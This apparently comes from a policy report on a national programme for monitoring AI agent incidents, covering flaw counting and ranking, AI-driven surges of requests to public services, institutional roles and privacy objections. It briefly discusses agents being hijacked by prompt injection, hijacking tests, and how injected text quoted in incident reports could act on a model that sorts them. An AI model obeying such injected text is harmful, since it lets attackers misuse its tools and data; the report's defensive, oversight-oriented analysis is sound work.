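- Analysts rarely try to forecast AI incidents, although this is established practice in aviation and epidemiology.

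The counting problem is fairly simple to solve for vulnerability monitoring, because staff can record each flaw once and list the affected deployments under it, as the CVE system does with products and versions. The lack of near-miss tracking matters more, because near-miss reports would arrive before anyone suffers harm.

Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A programme that accepted reports only from operators' automated monitors could therefore miss a large share of incidents. The programme should also have a form that an employee or the owner of an affected website can fill in without any knowledge of language models.

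### Ranking weaknesses and checking repairs

The programme should publish each flaw's severity and spread separately, together with how often the attack works and whether an attacker can automate it. A single score that multiplied damage by users would not be very helpful, because it would hide differences in how flaws have to be fixed. Suppose that one flaw exposes the calendars of two million people who use a hosted assistant, and another lets an attacker make payments through a purchasing agent that 300 companies have installed. The assistant's vendor can repair its service for everyone at once, but someone has to contact the 300 companies and check that each has updated.

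Trends in incident counts are easy to misread because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, a count depends on how readily people report incidents, how many systems are in use, and how often each use causes harm. If reported hijackings double while the number of agents triples, and people report as readily as before, the rate per agent has fallen by a third.

Counts of database entries can be misleading because some entries summarise many cases. In a trial analysis of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in a public database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. They decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and a government should be as willing to admit that it doesn't know.

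Gold Eagle, the US federal clearinghouse, already takes in software flaws that AI tools have found, checks them, removes duplicates and discloses them through CISA's VINCE platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A White House official told Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that engineers from industry and government would then rank and fix the flaws. Developers of open-source AI models are also involved, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. Few of the flaws Gold Eagle handles are likely to be in agents, but its process would still suit agents if staff could record partial remedies.

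Someone also has to check whether the flaw was repaired. For software that operators install themselves, the programme could scan again and ask the operators on its inventory whether they have made the repair. For a hosted assistant, testers would have to repeat the original attack, many times if the attack succeeds only occasionally.

### Surges in requests to public services

Scans and flaw reports would miss some weaknesses. Many public services cope with demand partly because applying is tedious, and AI makes it much less so. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies surges in the number or complexity of requests that strain a service.

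Researchers looked at 12 countries and used language models to find 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed in a way consistent with that, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. After a person had checked every case, 84 remained. Government officials had made the attribution in 58 of them.

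Some German social courts attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. The Australian government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on a public consultation.

None of this proves that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim it does. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. The study's definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots, and in almost every case people seem to have used a model to write the text and then submitted it themselves. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. The strain has been moderate so far, and the cases are mainly a warning about what could happen once agents can also find the right form, fill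 it in and follow up for a reply.

A cyber agency would probably miss such a surge in submissions, because nobody breaks in, most of the requests are lawful, and the court's computers run normally while its backlog grows. The department that runs the service would notice first, if it tracks how many submissions arrive and how long they are. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments audit their services in advance. They think the near-term risk is highest where a successful application is worth a lot of money and complicated rules have kept people from applying, as with tax returns and court claims.

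Early warning would be especially valuable here because the quickest remedies are the least fair. A department can introduce a fee or require an in-person visit almost at once, but these measures deter poor and vulnerable people most. Identity checks that make a per-person limit possible, or a simpler form that staff can process faster, take much longer to build. Governments had added obstacles such as fees or in-person visits in 14 of the 84 cases and introduced their own AI tools in 21.

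### Who should run the programme

Five kinds of institution could do some of this work. The table describes what is typical, and details differ between countries.

| Institution | Access | Skill | Powers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National cyber agency | Scans, flaw reports, foreign counterparts | Strong on software and networks, weaker on model behaviour | Often advisory outside government | Part of government, sometimes part of an intelligence service |
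| AI institute | Unreleased models, by agreement | Strong on model behaviour | Usually none over companies | Needs developers' goodwill |
| Sector regulator | The banks, hospitals or other bodies it supervises | Knows the sector, may have few AI specialists | Can often inspect, demand records and impose fines | Usually separate from the companies, but sees one sector |
| Information-sharing centre | Whatever members choose to share | Members' own security staff | None | Depends on its members |
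| Investigation board | All the evidence about a few events, if the law lets it demand it | Would have to recruit specialists | Could compel evidence and recommend changes | High, if it has its own budget |

A national cyber agency is best placed to keep the central record, because it already handles software flaws and knows whom to contact. The AI institute should test agents, since it has the staff to do so, and sector regulators are better placed to collect inventories from companies they already regulate. These bodies would need a standing rule to share reports within hours, which might have sped up Australia's response to the Medicare breach.

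The information-sharing centre proposed in the US AI Action Plan could start quickly, and companies may be more candid with it than with a regulator. But it can't make a careless company join or tell the truth, so it would work better as an addition to a public programme than as a replacement.

An investigation board should be separate from all of them because it might have to investigate the cyber agency. Australia's review of the Medicare breach lacked this separation. The board would also need a legal right to demand records, which METR did not have.

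In the United States, the division of work is confused. CISA helps manage Gold Eagle but was "nowhere to be seen" in the White House's new AI task force (Geller 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Experts thought CISA's absence could make it harder for the task force to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA had set up new councils for these companies in the summer (Edwards 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

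On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). CISA already has a reporting form and contacts in these industries. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share information about threats, was close to expiring. Congress could increase voluntary reporting more by renewing the Act than the task force could by encouraging companies to report.

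*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report, published in August, that called for the US to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as the lead agency. This would help protect AI companies' models and data centres. It would do less for a hospital that runs a badly configured agent, so the agencies responsible for other sectors would still need to be involved.

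### Objections to central monitoring

The most serious objection is that a government could use the programme to watch its citizens. An inventory might show which newspaper, law firm or charity uses which agent, and agents' logs can contain almost anything their users have typed. China's count of OpenClaw installations is likely to add to this worry, because it came from a centre under the police ministry.

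Most of the six functions don't need personal data. To warn a hospital, a CERT needs to know the product, its version and its permissions, but not what a doctor asked the agent. The law should keep private individuals out of the inventory, bar the programme from routinely collecting prompts, and stop police from using the inventory without a court order. Not collecting logs is safer than removing names from them because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data.

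A central store would also attract attackers, especially if it showed which organisations have which unfixed flaws. The programme should keep the list of flaws and the list of organisations on separate systems, restrict who can match them, and delete working attack code once the testers no longer need it. These steps reduce the damage from a theft but can't rule one out. Without a central store, the same information would stay scattered among vendors and researchers, where attackers can also steal it and defenders have trouble finding it.

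Pustozerova and colleagues describe some less obvious dangers. An attacker might break into a company's agent just to force the company to file a report that reveals trade secrets. Someone could also submit false reports and compare them with the published totals to work out what happened to a competitor. They suggest that standard reports use fixed categories instead of free text, each broad enough to cover a fair number of incidents.

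They also warn that attackers could exploit agents used to file or analyse reports. Reports about prompt injection will often quote the malicious text, so if the government uses a language model to sort them, the model will process that text too. Staff should give that model no tools and no access to the rest of the store.

The programme's cost depends mostly on how many incidents it investigates in depth. CAISI's staff needed only several days to improve AgentDojo for their hijacking tests, though the tests took more work. METR's study of one incident used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. A sensible budget would therefore pay for a lot of testing and very few full investigations. Doing nothing also has a downside. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that wants US agencies to use agents more, CAISI has said that security worries "hinder adoption today" in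 those agencies.

Duplication is a stronger objection, given how much NIST's and CISA's work on software flaws has overlapped. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA already direct reports about agents to several offices, and a new programme could easily become one more. To avoid this, the programme should use CVE identifiers wherever they exist and accept reports through a form that companies already know. One office should forward each report to the others, so that a company with a compromised agent doesn't have to work out which office to tell.
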